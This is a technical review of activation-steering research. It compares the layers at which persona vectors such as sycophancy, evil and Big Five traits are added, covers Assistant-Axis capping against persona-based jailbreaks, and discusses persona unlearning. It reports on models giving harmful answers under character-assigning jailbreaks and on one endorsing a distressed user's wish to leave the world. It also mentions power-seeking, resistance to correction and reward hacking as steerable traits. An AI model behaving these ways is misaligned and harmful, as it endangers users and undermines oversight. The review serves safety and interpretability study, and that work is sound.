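Layer sweeps for steering go back to contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023; ACL 2024). They built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference in activity at that letter between the two versions.

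They added the vector at each layer in turn, with a multiplier of 1 or −1, and measured how the probability of the matching answer changed on 50 new questions. They did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and self-preservation instinct. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, the effects peaked at or next to layer 13, a normalized depth of 0.41. In the 13B version, which has 40 layers, the best layer was usually 14 or 15, a depth of 0.35 to 0.38.

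Much of the later persona work uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Izawa and colleagues trace both choices to Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025 and tried every fourth layer to find effective ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 worked best for every trait except hallucination, for which layer 16 did. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues chose layer 16 for every trait. Izawa and colleagues used these layers without a new search, including for two traits they added, "passionate" and "loser".

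A search at every fourth layer finds the peak only roughly. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 gave the best result, and layers 16 and 24 did worse. If the effect rises to a single peak and then falls, the true peak could be anywhere from layer 17 to layer 23, a depth of 0.61 to 0.82. The same reasoning puts the peak in Llama-3.1-8B between layers 13 and 19, a depth of 0.41 to 0.59. The two depth ranges narrowly avoid overlapping, so the models probably do differ, but the search can't show that layer 20 is better than layer 19 or 21 in Qwen2.5-7B because it didn't test them.

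Researchers use "middle" inconsistently for layers at relative depths of both 0.50 and 0.71. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers traits such as altruism at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, a depth of 0.71, and counts it among the "later layers". Researchers also reuse layer numbers across models. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) takes a sycophancy vector at layer 20 in every model it tests and adds it at layers 19 to 21. Layer 20 is at a depth of 0.71 in a 28-layer model, 0.63 in a 32-layer model and 0.50 in a 40-layer model. Some studies choose a layer without testing steering across layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) selects layer 20 for agreeableness in Mistral-7B because of a probe's accuracy there, which assumes that a layer where a trait is easy to read is also a good place to change it.

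### What the sweeps found

Newer sweeps cover many more traits, though most try only a few layers. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits, some general (sarcastic, optimistic) and others specific to clinicians, schoolteachers or AI agents. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) steered three components of supportive empathy: acknowledging a person's feelings, interpreting their situation and asking questions about it.

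*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) covers four behaviours, including sycophancy. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the eight functions of Jungian typology, such as extroverted feeling and introverted thinking. Many psychologists dispute that typology, and the paper uses it only as a set of labels.

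Each depth below is the study's reported layer number divided by the number of layers in the model. In studies that count layers from 0, the steered layer is one deeper than the reported number.

| Study | Model (layers) | Traits | Layers tried | Best layer | Depth | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat (32) | Seven behaviours | All | 13 and neighbours | 0.41 | Probability of the matching answer |
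| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat (40) | Seven behaviours | All | 14 or 15 | 0.35–0.38 | Probability of the matching answer |
| Chen and colleagues, as reported by Izawa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Evil, sycophancy; hallucination | Every fourth | 20; 16 for hallucination | 0.71; 0.57 | Effect of steering |
| Chen and colleagues, as reported by Izawa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | The same traits | Every fourth | 16 | 0.50 | Effect of steering |
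| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Ten Big Five poles | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 20 for eight of ten | 0.71 | Trait score from a judge |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) | 53 traits | Five | 20 most often, then 25 | 0.56, 0.69 | Trait score from a judge |
| Zeng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b (24) | The same, without evil | Five | 15 most often | 0.63 | Trait score from a judge |
| Ha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (32) | Three components of empathy | Every fourth, 3 to 31 | 15 | 0.47 | Empathy score from a classifier |
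| Ha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Three components of empathy | Every fourth, 3 to 27 | 15 | 0.54 | Empathy score from a classifier |
| Azizi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Sycophancy | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 0.50 | First word of the answer |
| Azizi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Sycophancy | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 0.44 | First word of the answer |
| Azizi and colleagues | Mistral-7B (32) | Sycophancy | 19, 20, 21 | 19 | 0.59 | First word of the answer |
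| Zai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Eight Jungian functions | All | 5 to 18 | 0.16–0.56 | Range of questionnaire scores |
| Zai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) | Eight Jungian functions | All | 6 to 15 | 0.17–0.42 | Range of questionnaire scores |

The rows use different criteria for "best." Ha and colleagues chose layer 15 because steering there with a multiplier of 1 raised the intended component in all nine combinations of model and component. The increases ranged from 0.05 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but another layer may have had a larger effect on one component. Results at later layers depended more on the model, and steering at the final layer was unstable. Layer 31 exists only in Llama and Mistral, since Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers.

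Azizi and colleagues modified the steering vector. They estimated how sharply the model's output responds to small changes of the vector in each direction, and kept only the part of the vector that lies along insensitive directions. They then measured how often an unwanted first word remained more likely than a wanted one, such as "Actually" at the start of a correction. For sycophancy, this still happened on 50 percent of inputs in Qwen, 25 percent in Llama and 59 percent in Mistral, even at the best of three layers. The search did not include layer 20 in Qwen or layer 14 in Mistral, so it could not have favoured them.

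### A sharp peak in Qwen2.5-7B

Feng and colleagues show most clearly how quickly the effect weakens away from the best layer. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with a fixed multiplier of 1.0 and had GPT-4.1-mini score the trait in each response from 0 to 100. The table shows the mean over all ten poles and the scores for four of them. The unsteered scores come from a separate experiment in the same study.

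| Steered layer | Depth | Mean of ten | Gain | Inventive | Careless | Outgoing | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.4 | – | 63.3 | 2.8 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 50.5 | 1.1 | 66.5 | 3.6 | 48.3 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 53.0 | 3.6 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 56.5 | 17.2 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 56.9 | 7.5 | 78.8 | 15.6 | 65.6 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 71.4 | 22.0 | 88.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 56.7 | 7.3 | 75.3 | 17.5 | 63.9 | 21.2 |

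The average gain at layer 20 is three times the gain at layer 15 or 25. Carelessness accounts for more than a third of the layer 20 gain, but the gain for the other nine poles is still about twice as large at layer 20 (15.3 points) as at layers 15 and 25 (6.9 and 6.5).

Layer 20 did not win on dependable and calm, but the unsteered model already scored 93.5 and 96.1 on these poles, and no layer moved either score by as much as one point, so they don't count against layer 20. Two of its eight wins were narrow. "Self-interested" reached only 10.7 at layer 20 against 8.7 at layer 15, and "compassionate" reached 95.8 against 93.6 at layer 25. When Feng and colleagues measured layer 20 again in the other experiment, individual scores differed by up to 1.9 points, so a rerun might close gaps of about 2 points. The evidence for layer 20 therefore comes from the other six poles, where it leads by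 7 to 67 points.

### How the choice of strength can move the peak

The rule for setting steering strength at each layer of a sweep can determine which layer shows the largest effect. Suppose the residual stream has an average length of 10 at an early layer and 40 at a late one, and the two persona means are 1 unit apart at the early layer and 12 at the late one. A vector with a fixed length of 4 changes the stream by 40 percent of its length at the early layer and 10 percent at the late one. The raw difference in means changes it by 10 percent and 30 percent. A vector scaled to a fifth of the stream's length changes it by 20 percent at both.

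Most of the studies in the table, including those by Feng, Zeng and Ha and their colleagues, multiply the raw difference in means by a constant. Zai and colleagues scale the vector to the stream's length, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do, and try strengths up to that full length in both directions at each layer. In Qwen3-8B, they found peaks at layers 6 to 15, while Zeng and colleagues found them mostly at layer 20 or 25. The scaling rule could explain this gap if raw differences are too short at early layers to have much effect. But the two studies also tested different traits and scored different kinds of answer, so the rule may account for only part of it.

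Testing layers at one steering strength also shows little about their effect at another strength. At layer 20, doubling the multiplier raised Feng and colleagues' score for "nervous" from 45.6 to 96.8. They did not try a multiplier of 2 at layer 15, where the score might also have risen sharply.

Steering can fail even at a good layer if the intervention is wrong. *The Steerable Self*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared three interventions on the Big Five in small Llama chat models. Adding the difference in means raised the judge's scores by about 25 percent at the best layer. Adding a probe's weight vector, or deleting a direction from the stream, did not reliably change behaviour, although the peak layers were the same for all three. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, a talk on the same comparison, Sheta reported that agreeableness and extraversion were the most reliably steerable traits, while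 neuroticism was hard to raise or lower. Feng and colleagues, however, could steer Qwen2.5-7B almost to the top of the scale for nervousness. A trait that is hard to steer in one model family may therefore be steerable in another, and its "best layer" in the first carries little information.

### Trait scores without coherence scores

Strong steering can also make the text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Standard benchmarks did not detect the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within 0.5 percent of the original for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's free responses were incoherent.

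A fair comparison would let each layer use whatever strength suits it, as long as the text remains coherent. With T(l, α) for the average trait score at layer l and strength α, and C(l, α) for the average coherence score, the best layer would be

l* = the layer l with the highest value of max T(l, α), over all α for which C(l, α) ≥ 80.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering methods at matched levels of coherence and found that their ranking depended on the level chosen. In Qwen2.5-7B, at a coherence of 80, a difference-in-means vector applied at constant strength scored 74.8 for trait alignment, and another constant-strength method scored 70.9. At the level of coherence that prompting achieves, the difference-in-means vector scored only 34.8, and the other method scored 52.3. The ranking of two layers could also reverse depending on the coherence required.

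The layer comparisons by Feng and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues use only the trait score. Zai and colleagues discarded any setting at which fewer than 80 percent of runs produced a readable answer sheet, which is a list of digits from 1 to 5. That excludes complete breakdowns, but a model may still produce such a list at a steering strength that would make a paragraph incoherent. Ha and colleagues checked perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, and found a modest increase at multipliers of 1 and −1 and a larger one at 2. Izawa and colleagues' results suggest that perplexity is a poor substitute for a coherence score, because it did not track the decline in coherence in their tests.

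### Judges and answer formats

The choice of judge matters less when judges apply the same rubric to an obvious trait. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same responses for all ten poles at four strengths. The three scores never differed by more than 3.4 points, far less than the gap between layer 20 and its neighbours for the poles that moved. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as both the judge and one of the two models under test. On responses from Qwen2.5-7B, its scores for evil, hallucination and sycophancy followed the same trends across layers and strengths as GPT-4.1-mini's.

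Empathy is harder to score. Ha and colleagues rated the same responses with a classifier trained on human annotations and with GPT-5-mini. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B towards interpreting the person's situation, with a multiplier of 2 at layer 15, the average score rose by 0.47 with the classifier but fell by 0.005 with GPT-5-mini. The unsteered responses had scored 0.16 with the classifier and 1.775 out of 2 with GPT-5-mini, which left little room for improvement on the GPT-5-mini score. For this component in Qwen, only the classifier's scores are evidence that steering at layer 15 works.

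The form of the answer may affect the best layer more than the judge does. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layers by the probability of a single answer letter, and Zai and colleagues by digits on a questionnaire. Their best layers are mostly at relative depths between 0.2 and 0.4, while studies that score free responses put the best layer between about 0.5 and 0.7. The comparison is loose because the models, vectors and strengths also differ, but it is a reason not to reuse a layer chosen on multiple-choice questions for open conversation. Panickssery and colleagues found that their vectors also changed free-form answers, so a layer chosen this way can work there even if it isn't the best one.

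### How much the best layer varies by trait and by model

A single study often finds nearly the same best layer for many traits within one model. All seven behaviours peaked at nearby layers in Llama 2, and all the Big Five poles that moved clearly in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at layer 20 on a grid of five. Zeng and colleagues found that the best layers clustered tightly, and used layer 20 for every pair of general traits they tested together in Qwen3-8B. Of their 53 traits, the nine agentic ones, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, add little evidence of clustering because they were already strong without steering and gained only 3.8 points on average in Qwen3-8B.

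Zai and colleagues found a much wider spread, of 13 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 9 in Qwen3-8B. Part of this spread is probably noise, because they chose the layer with the largest difference between the highest and lowest questionnaire scores. When the true effect is small, chance can determine which of more than thirty layers has the largest difference. In Llama, the deepest of the chosen layers, 18, was for introverted intuition, whose score never rose more than a point above its unsteered value and was highest when they subtracted the vector. Without introverted intuition, the chosen layers range from 5 to 12. The three functions with the largest effects, each about 50 points on a 100-point scale, peaked at layers 7, 7 and 12, and noise probably doesn't explain those early peaks.

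The best layers also vary more when a study includes behaviours that are not personas. In Llama-3.1-8B, Azizi and colleagues found that the best layer was 10 for refusing harmful requests, 14 for sycophancy, 16 for positive sentiment and 20 for toxicity. They chose from three candidate layers per behaviour, and the candidates differed between behaviours, so the results suggest at most that one layer is unlikely to suit all four.

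For the same traits and procedure, the best depth differs between models by up to about 0.2, which is the gap between the two defaults, 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues' most frequent best layers are only 0.07 apart, at 0.56 and 0.63, but they conclude that no layer is best in every model. Studies of the same model disagree about as much. In Qwen2.5-7B, the recommended layer is 20, 15 or 14, a range in depth of 0.50 to 0.71. A researcher who copies a layer from a paper on the same model can therefore be several layers away from the best choice for a new trait or measure.

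Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, published at the EACL conference in 2026, object to fixed layers for these reasons and choose layers automatically. For each Big Five trait they make a very small change at each candidate layer, on prompts that have nothing to do with the trait, and compare the model's next-token probabilities before (p₀) and after (p₁):

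S(l) = λ₁‖p₁ − p₀‖ + λ₂KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) + λ₃ · (flip rate)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The flip rate is how often the most likely token changes. The layer with the highest S becomes the trait's default. For each new prompt, the method also finds the layer where steering changes the output most, then steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the default and 0.2 on the layer for that prompt.

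The score S measures how much the output changes, whether or not it changes towards the trait. A layer could therefore score highly because the network is sensitive to almost any disturbance there. Bhandari and colleagues also add a vector of the same length at every layer, which is a larger relative change where the residual stream vector is shorter. To keep the text fluent, they use the highest steering strength at which average fluency is at least 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

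The best layer to steer might change during a response. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) track the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each persona's vector at every layer as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generates text. They subtract each similarity's running average and then compare the personas with one another. In one example, the personas for power-seeking and resistance to correction peaked at very different depths, and the peaks moved as the response went on.

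The first of these observations follows from the definition. With two personas, one score is s₁ − s₂ and the other is s₂ − s₁, so one is always highest at the layer where the other is lowest. The movement over time does not follow from the definition, but cosine similarity measures how closely the residual stream already points along the vector, not how strongly the model would respond to more of it.

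The steering results are better evidence. Wicaksana and colleagues' method adds each persona's vector at whichever layer currently scores highest for it. They compared it with one method that averages the vectors and another that gives each persona its own fixed layer. Across seven personas, two models and two ways of computing the vectors, their method gave the strongest control in 21 of 28 cases, 15 of them statistically significant. For power-seeking in Llama, with ordinary difference-in-means vectors, each unit of steering strength raised the judge's score by 0.365, compared with 0.216 for fixed layers. For sycophancy in Mistral, fixed layers did far better, raising the score by 0.299 per unit while their method lowered it by 0.014. Their method also adds the average of all the vectors at every layer while the model processes the prompt, so its advantage may not come only from how it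 chooses layers.

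## At what depth is the default Assistant persona measured and held in place?

Lu and colleagues measure the default Assistant persona halfway through the network and hold it in place later, at roughly 70% to 90% of the depth. Their direction for the Assistant exists at every layer, and adding it at a single middle layer also changes behaviour. However, they compared layers only for activation capping, a second method that acts when activity along the direction falls below a set minimum. Their results therefore show where capping works best, but not whether the middle is the best place to add the direction.

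### The Assistant Axis at every layer

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At the middle layer of each model, they computed an average vector for each of 275 roles, or two vectors if the model played the role fully in some responses and partly in others. They ran PCA on each model's set of 377 to 463 vectors. The first component orders the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lies almost at the end with reviewers and consultants.

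PCA uses no label for the Assistant, so PC1 need not track it, and in Llama 3.1 70B it did not do so clearly. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, which they computed at every layer:

aₗ = (mean of hₗ for the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

The cosine similarity between this axis and PC1 is above 0.60 at all layers of the three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. But a cosine of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, with only 36 percent of the axis's squared length along PC1. Because the comparison is made within each layer, it doesn't show that the axis points the same way at layer 10 as at layer 50, or that the Assistant is equally easy to tell from other characters at both.

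### Adding a constant push or setting a floor

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding it at one middle layer. They used persona-based jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a character who would give them. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate considerably, mostly because the models redirected their answers to something harmless.

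A constant push also changes activity that is already typical of the Assistant. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the risk to the model's other abilities as the reason for developing activation capping. With v̂ as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ as the minimum, the update at a layer is

h ← h − v̂ · min(h · v̂ − τ, 0)

If the projection h · v̂ is at least τ, the second factor is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v̂ to raise the projection to τ. With v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so the update adds one unit of v̂ and gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. The activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, so it doesn't change. Adding one unit of v̂ to every activation would instead raise both projections, to 3 and 5.8.

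Despite its name, this capping operation sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for a maximum and "floor" for a minimum. It applies pushes, caps and floors only at layer 35, while a model writes out its reasoning. It uses different directions for a different purpose, but it shows that capping can be done at a single layer.

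Lu and colleagues chose the floor, τ, from the projections of 912,000 responses, most of them in an assigned character. Of the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the 25th gave the best results. The percentiles appear to count down from the Assistant end of the axis, because the average default response lies near the 25th percentile and the paper describes the 1st as stricter than the 25th. If so, the chosen floor is higher than about three quarters of the projections. It would also raise a good share of ordinary Assistant activity, usually by a small amount, because it lies near the Assistant's own average.

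### The sweep over capped layers

Lu and colleagues capped blocks of adjacent layers in Qwen and Llama, varying the centre and width of the block. Each layer had its own axis and minimum.

| Model (layers) | Widths tried | Spacing of centres | Best block | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (64) | 4, 8, 16 | 2 layers | 46–53 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (80) | 8, 16, 24 | 4 layers | 56–71 | 0.70–0.89 |

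The researchers judged each setting by how much it reduced harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts and how it changed scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on the four tests. Anthropic's summary puts the cut at roughly 50 percent. If the starting rates were the same as in the steering experiment, the models would still give harmful answers to between a quarter and a little over a third of the jailbreak prompts after a 60 percent cut.

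Lu and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the best setting and to measure its effect, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed several long conversations with the chosen settings. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped model endorsed the idea. With capping, the model recognized the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

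The intermediate block width worked best in both models, so capping more layers is not always better. Lu and colleagues write that capping has a useful effect only when it is applied to several layers at once. However, the narrowest blocks they tested had four layers in Qwen and eight in Llama, so their results don't show how much weaker the effect of capping a single layer would be.

### Possible reasons for capping late and at several layers

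The simplest explanation for the difference in depth is that the two experiments had different aims. The push tested whether the axis affects behaviour, and a middle layer was enough for that. The capping sweep was meant to find the best trade-off between safety and ability. A late block could give the best trade-off because it interferes less with mathematics or instruction following, even if a middle block prevented more harmful answers. Researchers would also have to try the push at layers 46 to 53 and the floor at layer 32 to separate the effect of the operation from that of depth.

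Lu and colleagues repeated the capping sweep with PC1 in place of the Assistant Axis. The best blocks were slightly earlier in Qwen and mostly earlier in Llama, and capping prevented fewer harmful answers than it had with the Assistant Axis. The models, the operation and the candidate layers were the same, so the best depth for capping depends partly on which direction is capped.

Several layers may need a floor because the prompt for a villain is still in the context, and layers after the first floor can write that information into the stream again. Suppose each layer lowers the projection by 0.5 and τ is 3 throughout. With a floor at layer 46 alone, the projection would fall to −0.5 by layer 53. With a floor at each of the eight layers, it would still be 3. A constant push can be large enough to compensate in advance for what later layers subtract, but a floor adds only what is missing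 at its own layer. This explanation is conjecture, and measuring how quickly the projection falls after a single floor would test it.

Capping this late is hard to reconcile with a proposal in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model could count as a mind. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that persona directions act as early switches that determine later computations. If so, steering too late should fail, and they cite two studies in which steering worked in a narrow central band of layers and had essentially no effect in late layers.

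*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some support in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream at one layer into a small number of active directions, called features, from a large learned set. It steered the model with one feature at a time at layers 9, 17 and 22. The number of features that brought out Assistant behaviour fell from eight at layer 9 to five at layer 17 and two at layer 22. Steering with four of the eight could make the model interrupt a role or story with the Assistant's own commentary, and three of those four worked even after the model had already replied in character. Over the same layers, features for tone went from 5 to 48 to 36, and features for concepts such as animals or teaching went from 2 to 24 to 42. The Assistant counts are very small and come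 after heavy filtering, but the order fits a network that settles who is speaking before the style and content.

Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29, at a relative depth of 0.85, because steering there had little effect in early trials. Llama's capped block extends past that depth, but Llama has 24 layers left after the first capped one, while the small Gemma model has only five after layer 29. The number of remaining layers may matter more than relative depth.

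Capping late layers can also work through the text the model generates. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a jailbreak tells Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. The projection on the Assistant Axis drops at the start without capping, but stays in the default range with capping at layers 46 to 53. Lu and colleagues took these readings at the middle layer, which is below all the capped layers. Since the user's messages were the same in both runs, capping could have raised the readings only through the words the model sampled.

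The middle-layer reading follows the text closely. In other conversations, the content of the latest user message predicted between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. A floor applied in late layers may therefore need to change only some of the words in an answer, because the lower layers then process a more Assistant-like text. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Applying the floor while forcing the model to produce the same words it produced without it would show how much of the effect depends on the text.

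### Layers and thresholds in other languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated their minimum values on English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. At layer 32, the cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Sampling noise explains little of this spread, since two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886.

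Languages with more pages on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was the main exception, at 0.621, even though it is among the best represented languages and Qwen's developer is Chinese. The gaps between languages with many, some and few web pages narrowed in later layers, but their order stayed the same at every depth. The late layers that Lu and colleagues capped therefore have somewhat more consistent axes across languages than the middle layers.

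The English thresholds for capping do not carry over to other languages. At layers 46 to 53, Yoo and colleagues projected each language's average default response onto the English axis and subtracted the English minimum. Only English was above the minimum. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the average default response even with no jailbreak or assigned role, and the change would be largest for languages with few web pages. Capping rarely adds much in English, but in Swahili it would act more like constant steering.

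A low projection doesn't necessarily mean a weaker Assistant. Residual stream vectors also tend to be shorter in languages with few web pages, which by itself makes projections smaller. Yoo and colleagues offer some evidence that vector length isn't the only cause. They measured how far successful jailbreaks had moved responses from the default, relative to vector length. The average distance was 0.080 for languages with many web pages and 0.057 for those with few, so jailbreaks succeeded with a smaller shift in languages with few pages. These averages cover only two and three languages, and their margins of error overlap.

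Whether the same layers are best in other languages remains open, because Yoo and colleagues reused the English block of layers and did not run capped conversations. They did test a constant push in nine languages, which lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1 to 22.9 percent on average. Each language's own axis had an advantage of about two percentage points over the English one, mainly when they steered away from the Assistant. So although the English minimum fails in other languages, the English direction works fairly well.

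### Base models and pretraining

Lu and colleagues tested whether the main differences between characters already exist in base models by running the base version of Gemma 2 27B on responses that the chat version had written in its roles. The base model's first three principal components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the chat model, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of PC1. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it processes their words, but because both models processed the same text, it does not show that the base model would play them in the same way.

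Steering gives causal evidence that the axis already affects which kind of person a base model writes as. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The base models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues suggest that later training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

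Directions for single traits form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the training of the base model OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, though humour was still hard to steer at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4 percent of the way through training, except that evil vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

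These experiments reveal less about depth because Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at 16 or 20, citing earlier work on chat models. Both models have 32 layers, so these are depths of 0.50 and 0.63. Steering at the same layer worked early in pretraining and after all later training, so a depth that suits a chat model can work long before the model is trained for chat. The best layer could still have moved during training, but experiments at a fixed layer can't show whether it did.

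## Does the layer that reads a persona best also steer it best?

The layer with the highest probe accuracy is often not the best one to steer, and steering there can do almost nothing. In several studies, a more useful way to choose a steering layer is to rank layers by the distance between the two groups of activations relative to their spread. Testing a few of the top-ranked layers usually finds one that steers nearly as well as the best layer.

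The question matters in practice because measuring how well a layer reads a persona takes less work than testing how well it steers one. A researcher who has computed a persona direction already has the activations needed to measure separability at every layer. A steering sweep requires generating new responses at every layer and strength, and using a judge to score them.

### Clear separation with little effect

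Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, ran both kinds of test on personas. They needed to choose a layer in which to change a model's weights so that it would not adopt an unwanted persona even when prompted to. They studied five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) in six models, and paired each persona with a desirable counterpart, such as an honest and supportive assistant for the sycophantic one. They computed the persona direction as the difference in means between responses to the same questions in the two characters.

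To rank the layers, they gave each model 30 questions under a persona instruction and again under the counterpart instruction. They projected the activity at the last prompt token onto the direction and calculated Cohen's d:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

Here m₁ and s₁² are the mean and variance of the projections under the persona instruction, and m₀ and s₀² are those under the counterpart instruction. Any ties were broken by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen persona prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen counterpart prompt. An AUC of 1.00 means perfect separation.

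Li and colleagues then tested steering at the six layers with the highest d. They subtracted twice the direction at every token while the model followed the persona instruction, and a judge scored the responses from 0 to 100. They chose the layer with the highest d among those whose score drop was within three points of the largest.

For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 had the highest d, but the steering test selected layer 16, where the score fell from 100 to 56.8. The layers are adjacent, so the ranking by d was nearly right. But the rule picks the more separable layer when candidates are within three points of the best, so layer 15 must have done more than three points worse than the best candidate.

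Hallucination in Gemma-4-12B is a much clearer failure. Layer 42 separated the prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 and a d of 9.07, yet steering there lowered the score by only 1.5 points, from 96.8 to 95.3. Under the three-point rule, none of the other five candidates can have lowered it by more than 4.5 points.

Failures like this were uncommon. In 24 of the 30 combinations of model and persona, steering at the chosen layer lowered the score by at least 19 points. Four of the six exceptions involved the evil persona in models that scored only 27 to 57 before steering, so their scores had less room to fall. The chosen layers in the two Llama models lie at depths of 0.40 to 0.63, similar to the depths of the best layers in ordinary steering sweeps. However, Li and colleagues steered only at highly separable layers, so less separable layers at similar depths might have worked just as well.

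Layer 42 was still useful for training. Li and colleagues trained Gemma to lower its projection there at the end of the prompt, while keeping the rest of the activity close to the counterpart's. On a scale where 100 means no sign of the persona, its score rose from 7.9 to 75.5, although response quality fell from 80.4 to 67.7. Training could alter the weights of every layer up to 42, while steering there affected only what came after it, so a late layer can provide a good training signal even if it is a poor place to steer.

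### Reading, removing and adding sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared reading with ablation in Gemma-2-9B-it, which has 42 layers. They used system prompts to induce three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing to preserve warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. They ran the model on 948 situations under each of these prompts and under a neutral one. They recorded the activation at the last prompt token and subtracted the neutral activation for the same situation, because the situations accounted for most of the variation.

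For each kind of sycophancy, they used PCA to find 32 directions that captured its differences from neutral. They removed those directions at one layer and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). They compared this with removing 32 random directions and with setting the whole layer's activity to zero:

share = (KL for the sycophancy directions − KL for random directions) / (KL for the whole layer − KL for random directions)

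| Layer | Depth | Silhouette score | Share, warmth | Share, approval | Share, conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.33 | 0.138 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 18 | 0.43 | 0.365 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.25% |
| 22 | 0.52 | 0.266 | 6.32% | 0.79% | 1.19% |
| 26 | 0.62 | 0.162 | 3.35% | 1.10% | 4.38% |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.142 | 0.80% | 0.54% | 0.61% |
| 34 | 0.81 | 0.140 | 0.79% | 0.42% | 0.34% |

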